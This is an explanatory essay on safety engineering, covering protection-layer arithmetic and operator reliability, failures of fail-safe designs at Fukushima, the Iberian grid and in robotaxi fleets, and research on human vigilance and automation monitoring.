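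*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in the technique has revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Versions from a single model might share more mistakes than the students' programs did, so engineers still need to measure how often the versions fail together.

### Accidents in which every part works

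A calculation based on failures also misses accidents in which nothing fails. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were.

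Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As specified, it sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Engineers could not have predicted this sequence from any value of λ. Leveson argues that reliability figures should not be used to measure risk, because they give the probability of random failures, not accidents. She adds that if the engineers had foreseen the sequence, they would simply have made the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, which is better than calculating how often the problem would occur.

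She argues persuasively against treating the figure as the whole risk, but the arithmetic still helps engineers choose between designs, for example by showing how little a third identical device adds.

### The operator as one more layer

In a layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply this by the failure probability of each safeguard. Suppose the tank's ordinary controls fail once in ten years. If the single device has a failure probability of 0.0044, the tank overflows about once in 2,300 years. If an operator can also hear an alarm and close a valve by hand, engineers usually assign her a failure probability of 0.1, which changes the estimate to once in 23,000 years.

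In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain that a failure probability of 0.1 means the operator responds correctly at least nine times out of ten. They accept this figure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. The operator also needs explicit instructions and feedback that the action is working, and the response must not depend on several people. These limits are based on older estimates for nuclear control rooms, in which a worker with 10 minutes had a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis and one with 40 minutes had a 99 per cent chance.

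For less favourable conditions, Bridges and colleagues start with an error rate based on how often the operator practises the response, then multiply it by a penalty for each adverse condition. By their formula, an operator who practises once a year, in otherwise ideal conditions, fails about 2 per cent of the time. A boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies this rate by five, and a twelve-hour working day multiplies it by five again, bringing it to about 55 per cent. The penalties are rough, and the consultants adapted them from a method for nuclear plants.

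If the operator's probability of failure is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the estimate for the tank worsens from one overflow in 23,000 years to one in 4,600, which is five times the risk with the same equipment. Bridges and colleagues would not count this operator at all, because they exclude any human layer that fails more than one time in ten. The estimate would then return to one overflow in 2,300 years.

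Drills provide some evidence for the customary figure. Bridges and colleagues report 98 tests at three chemical companies, in which operators responded to 12 different alarms. Every operator did the right thing in time. Average response times ranged from two to seven minutes, and operators had at least ten minutes to respond. But the tester started each drill by handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills tested whether operators knew what to do, not whether they would have noticed the alarm.

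The operator must also be independent of whatever has gone wrong. The supervisor was not independent at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, where a petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, the report by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes a tank with a level gauge, three alarms and a separate switch that should have shut the pipeline automatically. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck. All three alarms depended on it, so none sounded, and the supervisor, who relied on the alarms, did not know that the tank was still filling.

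The switch also failed. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and they had not fitted it. A routine test could therefore leave the switch disabled, whereas engineers who use λT/2 assume that a test restores the device. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people.

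Fuel companies later submitted layer of protection analyses to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Most used a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator's response, copied from IEC 61511 without evidence. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and two layers often seemed to share the same level device. The analyses also commonly assumed that a tank gauge would fail about once in ten years. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck 14 times in just over three months, although staff had dealt with the earlier cases.

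Regulators have not settled on a better estimate of operator reliability. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers how companies should manage such alarms but does not settle what figure to use. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) warns that focusing on the estimate can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent operator errors.

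Even a well-supported figure of 0.1 would apply only to familiar alarms with prepared responses. Bridges and colleagues do not allow a company to count an operator as a layer if she has to diagnose a novel fault. The method therefore gives no figure for unforeseen faults, even though dealing with them is a main reason for keeping a human backup.

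## What happens when the safe state is itself dangerous?

The calculations for the petrol tank all assumed that shutting the pipeline makes the tank safe. This is true of a tank about to overflow, at any time of day and in any weather. Many machines have no state that is always safe. Closing a valve, for example, may contain a leak but also cut off cooling.

### The cooling valves at Fukushima Daiichi

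Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had two emergency cooling systems called isolation condensers, A and B. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor flows through pipes into a tank of cold water, condenses, and runs back into the reactor. This needs no pump, so the condenser can cool a reactor during a power cut if its valves are open. According to the plant's procedures, the two condensers could run for about six hours before anyone had to refill the tanks.

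The pipes passed outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a burst pipe could release radioactive steam. Each condenser therefore had four valves to seal off its pipes and a circuit to detect a burst. The Japanese government's investigation committee explains the circuit in *IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its interim report. Current normally flows through the circuit. When steam rushes out of a break, the pressure at the outside of a pipe bend rises to more than three times the pressure at the inside. The circuit then opens, the current stops, and a relay starts the motors that close the valves.

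Like a railway signal, the circuit goes to its safe state when it loses current. Here that means closing the valves, so a flat battery has the same effect as a burst pipe. Closing them is right if a pipe has burst, but wrong if the pipes are intact and the reactor needs cooling.

An earthquake shut down the reactor at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and both condensers started automatically six minutes later. At about 15:03 the operators switched them off, because they expected the reactor to cool faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. They then ran condenser A in short bursts. At about 15:37, after the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment, Unit 1 lost AC and DC power at almost the same time. When the detection circuit lost power, it signalled the valves to close.

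The valves also needed power to close, and closing took 20 to 30 seconds. One valve outside the containment closed completely, although no operator had touched it. The four inside seem to have stopped partway, probably because their AC supply failed before they finished closing. The valves' final positions thus depended on the order in which the water reached different equipment.

Very little steam seems to have passed through them afterwards. Seven months later, condenser A's tank was still about 65 per cent full. The normal level is about 80 per cent, and the condenser had used some of the missing water before the tsunami. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

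The fail-safe circuit was only one reason the cooling stopped. Plant data suggest that the operators had closed condenser A's return valve shortly before the power failed, so someone would have had to reopen it anyway. The automatic closure made recovery much harder because it also affected the valves inside the containment. Without AC power, nobody could open those valves from the control room, and opening them by hand would have meant entering the containment.

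The designers had a good reason to make the valves close. An earthquake can break pipes and cut off power at the same time, and a broken pipe could have kept leaking if the valves had stayed open. The committee found it very unlikely that the earthquake had broken the pipes, but the circuit would have closed the valves either way.

### What the operators knew about the condenser

The power failure also blanked the control panel. The operators could not see whether the valves were open, and could not remember whether they had last opened or closed the return valve. According to the committee, none of them realised that a loss of power would close the valves automatically. Their emergency manuals, written on the assumption that the instruments would still work, did not cover the loss of all AC and DC power.

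Nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. Some had heard from older colleagues that when it was working, steam roared out of two vents in the side of the building. For more than two and a half hours, nobody thought to check them.

There were other signs. A water gauge started working again at 16:42 and showed the level in the reactor falling, until the reading dropped off the scale 14 minutes later. Engineers at the site's emergency centre calculated at about 17:15 that the fuel could be exposed within an hour. At 17:50, operators on their way to check the condenser's tank turned back because of high radiation at the reactor building.

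At 18:18, some indicator lamps lit up again, perhaps because wet batteries had partly dried. They showed that a valve normally left open was closed, and the operators realized that the fail-safe circuit might have closed it. They opened the two outer valves of condenser A and went outside to look for steam. They could not see the vents, but they saw a little steam above the roof that soon disappeared. Fearing that the tank was short of water and that a pipe might burst, they closed the return valve again at 18:25.

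The committee concluded this closure made hardly any difference, because the condenser was barely working. The misunderstanding that followed was more serious. Staff at the emergency centre knew the operators had opened the valves at 18:18 but did not learn that they had closed one of them seven minutes later. The staff therefore believed the condenser was running, gave more attention to Unit 2, and made no preparations that day to pump water into Unit 1 with fire engines.

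When the committee asked staff of the plant's owner, TEPCO, what containment isolation valves do when the power fails, they all said they thought the valves would close. They knew the general rule but had not applied it to the condenser on the day. The committee blamed a lack of training for such an event, but acknowledged that the mistakes were easier to see in hindsight and that the emergency centre was dealing with six reactors at once. Better training might have led staff to start looking for another source of water hours earlier, though it could not have restored the AC power.

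### How power stations protected themselves and the Iberian grid collapsed

At Fukushima, the same valves protected against one hazard and worsened another. Disconnecting from the grid protects a power station when the voltage is too high, but it can endanger the grid. In the blackout of 28 April 2025, many stations in Spain disconnected within seconds of each other, the voltage rose further for those that remained, and more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power.

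The cause lies in reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the coils and capacitors in an alternating-current network store a little energy and give it back twice in every cycle. This exchange, which is the reactive power, does no useful work but affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Reactive power cannot travel far without causing large differences in voltage, so operators have to control it locally. Transmission lines can absorb or produce it, and they tend to raise the voltage when they carry little current.

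Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity that day. The large ones mostly absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the arithmetic for a typical setting, a power factor of 0.98:

reactive power = tan(arccos 0.98) × output ≈ 0.203 × output

If the output of such plants falls by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 MVAr less reactive power. Output fell by about that much in the 48 seconds after 12:32, and the voltage rose.

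The grid was already vulnerable because its operators had just damped two oscillations in the power flows, using measures that each tended to raise the voltage. In the previous half hour, they had reconnected transmission lines, reduced exports to France, and switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off plants that had been generating 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more across several provinces in the next two seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, describes this as a cascade. Each disconnection removed some absorption of reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, so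 the voltage rose for the plants that were still connected.

Some plants did not have to disconnect when they did. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found overvoltage settings below the required limits, and that some plants disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kV just before the first disconnection, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. But the protective devices often measure the voltage inside a plant's own network, where it can be higher.

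Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kV at times and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the later disconnections, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The rising voltage makes overvoltage protection the most likely explanation for many of them, but the panel confirmed it only for some.

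The grid also had an automatic defence that disconnects customers when the frequency falls. It worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, whereas this collapse began with voltage that was too high. Customers' equipment usually absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest would have lowered the voltage, but operators had to decide on each reactor and switch it manually.

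The panel did not attribute the blackout to any single cause. Its simulations indicate that more reserve capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It recommends, among other things, that renewable plants respond to the voltage, shunt reactors switch automatically, and small solar installations stay connected through short periods of high voltage. Grid rules had long required wind and solar plants to stay connected through sudden voltage drops, but Bialek notes that overvoltage had received much less attention.

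A plant that rides through a disturbance by staying connected exposes its own equipment to higher voltage, while most of the benefit goes to others on the grid. Setting the protection cautiously makes sense for the individual plant, so grid operators have to check the settings and regulators have to enforce them.

### The Cruise car that moved after it had stopped

A robotaxi's minimal risk condition can be a stop in its lane or at the kerb, and its software has to choose between them. Pulling over is usually better because it takes the car out of traffic, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 it was much worse than staying stopped in the lane would have been.

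A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which ran her over and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while the woman was pinned underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together, they led the car to continue when it should have made an emergency stop.

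Pulling over would have been reasonable if the crash had been a minor side impact. Human drivers do the same after a scrape, but they can also get out and look. The Cruise car had nobody on board to do this, and its software relied on the same wrong assessment of the crash both to choose the manoeuvre and to carry it out.

Staying still would have avoided the dragging. This suggests that if a car may have hit a person, it should not move until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or close by. Some cars would then block a lane after trivial bumps, which seems a reasonable tradeoff where traffic is slow.

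### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. The police reported no injuries.

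Some of the cars had stopped on the city's ring roads. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site a hundred days later, gives a slightly lower figure, 80 to 100 cars, and reports that several vehicles hit them from behind. One passenger or group was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The emergency button and the phone built into the rear screen brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually got the passengers out.

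The police initially blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, and this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" in which each car stopped where it was. That explanation fits the way so many cars stopped at once, but it is unsourced and is not an official finding.

If the explanation is right, the outage was an unusual common-cause failure in which every car may have reached its intended safe state. Stopping after losing contact would be a sensible precaution for one car on a quiet street. But a shared trigger stopped about a hundred cars, some of them on fast roads, and the people who might have helped the passengers had many cars to deal with at once. Waymo's cars also stalled and blocked traffic in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

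In both the Wuhan outage and the Spanish blackout, engineers had defined a safe state for a single machine, and it became dangerous when many machines entered it together. A company that tests its cars one at a time would not discover this danger. To find it, the company would have to cut the connection to a large part of the fleet, in a simulation or on a closed track, and see where the cars stop.

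A stopped car may also not stay safe for long. On 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge while stuck. A stationary electric robotaxi keeps using power for its computers, warning lights and communications. Once the battery is empty, the car cannot drive away when the road clears, and somebody has to come and move it.

### Keeping the machine running

Where stopping is dangerous, the alternative is a fail-operational design. An airliner's controls have to keep working until it lands, but a car may have to steer and brake for only another minute, until it reaches the hard shoulder or the next exit.

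A backup that has to work for only a minute can be far less reliable than the main system. Suppose, for illustration, that a backup steering system fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so that λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The probability that it fails during a one-minute drive to the shoulder is

10⁻⁴ × 1/60 ≈ 0.0000017

or less than two in a million. It is much more likely that the backup has already failed without anyone noticing. If the car tests it after every ten hours of driving, the formula for hidden faults, λT/2, gives

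(10⁻⁴ × 10)/2 = 0.0005

which is 300 times as high. Testing the backup at the start of every trip would therefore do more for safety than making it last longer once it has taken over.

The car needs a second way to steer and brake, with its own power supply and computer, and enough working sensors to detect the road ahead. All this adds cost, weight, and more parts that can fail or raise false alarms. A backup also doesn't help if it depends on the same cloud connection the main system has just lost.

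Another approach is a graded fallback, in which the car responds to each fault with the best option that the equipment that still works can support.

| Fallback | What must still work | When it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly to a suitable stopping place | Steering, brakes, computers and most sensors | The fault is worse than the car's self-checks indicate |
| Pull over to the shoulder or kerb | Steering, brakes, and a reliable view of the space beside and around the car | Somebody is next to or underneath the car |
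| Stop in the lane | Brakes and warning lights | Traffic is fast, the road bends, or the car is in a tunnel or on a level crossing |

The options higher in the table usually leave the car in a better place, but they depend on more equipment and more accurate judgement. Cruise's car pulled over when its software could not tell where the woman was. A graded fallback therefore needs a rule for what the car does when its software is uncertain. A car that has lost its connection could reasonably drive to the shoulder if its sensors and steering still work, but it should stay where it is if it cannot identify what it has just hit.

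The same idea applies to the other cases. A power station can tolerate high voltage briefly before it disconnects, and a robotaxi can keep driving for a while after it loses contact with the cloud. If these delays vary from one machine to another, a brief disturbance is less likely to shut them all down at once. Each delay must be short enough that the machine is not harmed in the meantime, which limits how much the delays can vary.

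### Why stopping is still usually best

Trains, lifts and factory machines stop every day because of minor faults, and hardly anyone investigates when nothing else happens. Accident reports cover the exceptions, so they cannot be used to estimate how often stopping prevents an accident. The accidents above are therefore not evidence that designers should generally prefer to keep a faulty machine running.

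When a machine is known to be faulty, stopping also relies on fewer of its parts than continuing does. A car needs only its brakes to stop in its lane. To keep driving, it has to rely on sensors and software that may be faulty, and a wrong decision at speed can kill someone. Even in Wuhan, where about a hundred cars stopped in the road, the police reported no injuries.

The argument for stopping gets weaker as traffic gets faster. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car that hits a stationary one at 70 mph has more than five times the energy it would have at 30 mph. The cars hit in the two Ford crashes of 2024 were stationary, and three people died. A robotaxi that had correctly followed its fallback and stopped in the same place would have been in similar danger.

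It therefore makes sense for cars to still stop by default in town, but to require enough backup equipment on fast roads for them to get out of traffic first. Chinese regulators are moving in this direction. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft mandatory national standard completed in June 2026 would require an automated car to respond reasonably using its on-board systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The car could still stop where that is reasonable, but the manufacturer could not rely on remote staff whom the car may be unable to reach.

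## Why do people miss the failures of a machine they are watching?

If a machine cannot always make itself safe, somebody has to notice when it goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to this job and that automation makes it harder. She was a psychologist who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Strauch (2017) found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper by late 2016.

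### The tasks nobody could automate

Designers who automate a plant may see its operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge points out that these tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and that the designers may have given little thought to how anyone will do them. Most involve watching the machine or taking over when it fails.

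According to the research she cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. The supervisor at Buncefield faced this problem because all three of his alarms depended on the gauge that had stuck.

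An alert operator may still be unable to judge what the machine is doing. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more precise criteria. For the same reasons, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If they don't, it is unclear whether the operator should overrule the computer, since the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough.

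Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge calls camouflage. Suppose a tank has a slow leak, and a controller keeps the level constant by letting in more liquid. The level gauge shows nothing unusual until the inlet valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to control.

Taking over is difficult because the operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who has only been watching lacks this knowledge and has no time to acquire it in an emergency. Manual skill also fades without use. If an out-of-practice operator makes a correction and the plant responds oddly, she may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the correction.

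Operators may also dislike the job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She describes the work as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or maintain the skills the responsibility requires.

### How long can a person keep watch?

The half-hour limit comes from research that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. Radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay were missing German submarines, and missed more as the flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies.

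Mackworth imitated the observers' task with his Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle on a plain white surface, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. Their detection rate fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar decline, and at least half of the loss usually occurred in the first 15 minutes.

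A 30-minute break fully restored performance. In another version, participants were encouraged by telephone after an hour to try harder, and their performance improved sharply, though the interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth's participants also did better when he told them how they were performing, but that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

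A 10 per cent fall is much smaller than Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" suggests. But the test was easier than most real monitoring in one important respect, because a skip came every 100 seconds on average, whereas an operator may wait years for a serious failure. Experiments show that people detect fewer signals when signals are rare.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Suppose a watcher reports 80 per cent of the signals at first and 70 per cent later. She may have become worse at distinguishing a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report one when she is unsure. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms. Its measure of sensitivity is

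d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If she wrongly reports a signal 5 per cent of the time throughout, d′ falls from 2.49 to 2.17, so she has become less sensitive. If her false alarms fall to 2.5 per cent, d′ hardly changes, and she has only become more cautious.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies found watchers became more cautious about reporting a signal, perhaps because they learned how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate suggest that a watcher may instead be looking away or daydreaming for part of the session. She then reports neither real signals nor false ones, so she can look cautious in the statistics. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which caution and lapses of attention predicted the decline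 in vigilance more consistently than a loss of sensitivity did.

The remedy depends on why the operator missed the failure. A brighter warning light may help an operator who has trouble seeing the signal, but one who is looking elsewhere needs a sound. A cautious operator needs to know that nobody will blame her for reporting a doubtful reading.

### Complacency or a sensible use of attention?

Most operators have other work to do while they monitor a machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between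 the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than those whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability, so boredom cannot explain the result. The participants seem to have stopped checking a routine that behaved predictably and focused on steering and fuel instead. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

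Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored an automated version. One likely reason is that a person at the controls notices when the system stops responding as expected.

"Complacency" implies that people check a machine less often than they should, which raises the question of how often that is. Suppose a machine fails λ times an hour on average and its operator checks it every T hours. As with the yearly test of the petrol tank's safety device, a failure then goes unnoticed for an average of T/2. If each check costs *c* in lost work, and each hour of unnoticed failure costs *h*, the total cost per hour is about

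*c*/T + λ*h*T/2

This is lowest when T = √(2*c*/λ*h*). If the machine becomes a hundred times as reliable, the operator should therefore check it a tenth as often. Unnoticed failures do a tenth as much harm in total, but each one lasts ten times as long before she finds it. An operator who had divided her time sensibly could therefore look complacent after an accident.

This argument does not excuse every missed failure. It requires the operator to know roughly how often the machine fails, which she may not know if the machine is new. The formula also assumes that harm builds up gradually, but a car at motorway speed can crash within seconds of a failure, so occasional checks are not enough. Finally, the formula does not fully account for the results of Parasuraman and colleagues, because some of the constant routines were unreliable and deserved frequent checks.

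Better discipline may not solve the problem. Rest breaks can reduce a decline in vigilance, but an operator who rarely checks a reliable machine because she has more urgent work would have to neglect that work to check more often. If her employer needs her to detect failures faster, it has to reduce her other duties or give her a better alarm.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The same trade-off appears in research on the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more a system automates, the better people are expected to perform while it works and the worse when it fails.

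The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA), such as a system that only diagnoses a fault and one that also chooses the response. Three of the meta-analysis's four researchers later defended it in a reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

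The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down. The harm seemed greatest when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was then −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and few of the tasks resembled work in a real control room.

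*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews carried out procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Contrary to the effect's predictions, more automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, did not reduce their workload, and improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

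Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The valve had failed but the computer support kept working, and working support might well help a crew manage a broken valve. The awareness questionnaire asked which measurements were important, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open or closed. The study also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

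The objection about the valve seems the weakest, because operators in a real plant often have to notice faulty equipment while the automation is still running. The experiment therefore tested something important, even if it was not exactly the lumberjack effect.

A bigger problem is that only eight crews worked under each condition. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. The crews also faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so after the first they may have expected another. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that automation does no harm when something fails.

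Another study of a complex control setting gives the critics some support. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that workload fell as automation increased, in normal and disrupted operation, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But a disruption in the traffic or process being controlled is not necessarily a failure of the automation, so this result is compatible with the lumberjack effect.

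A trade-off is reasonable to expect in simple tasks, especially when a person has other work and the automation chooses the actions. Its size for trained crews is uncertain. Results for drivers also differ between studies, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on partial automation as mixed.

### What counts as an automation failure?

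Jamieson and Skraaning also criticised the term "automation failure". They argued that experiments use too narrow a range of failures, often a sudden loss of the automation. In aircraft accidents, the automation may instead compensate for a broken part, enter a mode the pilots did not expect, or keep running on false sensor data, as it did on the Lion Air 737 Max.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) is a reply that emphasizes the display. It argues that pilots need to understand what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it works as designed but still creates a danger. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept of automation failure becomes harder to apply as researchers include more of the surrounding system, and argues for keeping several definitions.

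The definition of failure affects how far the experiments apply to real accidents. An operator will probably notice a total loss of automatic control, because the machine stops responding or a display goes blank. She is more likely to miss a failure in which the machine continues smoothly in the wrong direction. Experiments based on sudden breakdowns may therefore show a lot about how well people take over, but much less about how often they notice that they need to.

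In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to a more basic assumption, that people are unreliable parts whose variability engineers should eliminate. They cite a study of anaesthetists who had to rearrange a new patient monitor before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The equipment worked only because its users adapted it. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that they can spot a rare fault after hours of waiting, because the anaesthetists were actively using the monitor and knew what they needed from it.

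### Alarms and machines that "fail obviously"

Bainbridge considered several remedies and was frank about their limits.

| Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Have the operator write down readings | People can copy numbers without noticing what they are |
| Show target values beside the readings | Operators will not watch the display if the computer hardly ever fails |
| Make the computer fail more often on purpose | The operator stops trusting it |
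| Give the operator a period of manual control in each shift | Some processes do not allow it, so she needs a simulator |
| Practise emergencies in a simulator | Nobody can simulate an unknown fault |
| Shut down automatically | This suits only processes that are simple and cheap to stop |

She adds that some failures happen too fast for any person to respond. The process then needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses that practice has made automatic. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of dealing with trouble.

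For monitoring, her main remedy is an audible alarm, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary to reveal that an alarm has stopped working. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in laboratory research, people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals and sustain their performance longer. They do better still when a signal is both heard and seen.

Adding alarms can also make things worse. Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse the operator. People also learn to ignore false alarms. *Humans and Automation*, a review of how people use and misuse automation, says this often happens because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is.

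Suppose a hazard is present in one hour out of 10,000. An alarm detects it 99 per cent of the time, and sounds falsely in 1 per cent of the other hours. Over 10,000 hours, the operator hears about one true alarm and 100 false ones. An operator who assumes that any alarm is false will be right 99 per cent of the time, even though the alarm itself is quite accurate. Metrorail's controllers faced a similar problem before the Fort Totten collision.

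One solution is to sound the alarm only when two independent detectors agree. If each is as accurate as the first, they give a false alarm together only about once in 10,000 hours (0.01 × 0.01) and still detect 98 per cent of hazards (0.99 × 0.99). About half of the alarms are then real, provided the detectors share no common cause of failure. But a missed hazard becomes more dangerous if the operator comes to assume that no alarm means no hazard.

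A less demanding solution is to give warnings different levels of urgency. A reading from a single detector could go on a maintenance list, and matching readings from two could sound an alarm. At Fort Totten, this would have kept the doubtful readings out of the controllers' way without deleting them, as long as someone was required to work through the list.

Bainbridge also says that automatic systems "should fail obviously". People's performance often declines gradually under strain, which gives them time to cope. She advises against copying this in computers, because the person monitoring them would find a gradual decline difficult to notice. To avoid camouflaging failures, the automation should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. In the leaking tank, it could sound an alarm when the inlet valve opens further than normal, long before the level begins to drop.

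This advice is compatible with the graded fallback, in which a car with a fault continues slowly to a safer place, if the car alerts the driver to the fault at once, even while it is still driving well. The alert should also include what she now has to do, since a general warning would leave her to work out the cause while the car is moving.

A machine can warn people only about failures that some part of it detects. If a car's software does not recognise a stationary vehicle, the software will not trigger an alarm, and the car will keep driving towards the vehicle as if the road were clear. A separate sensor might catch the error if it works on a different principle. Without one, the driver has to notice the obstacle herself, with no warning of when to look.

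## What happens when an aircraft suddenly hands control back to its pilots?

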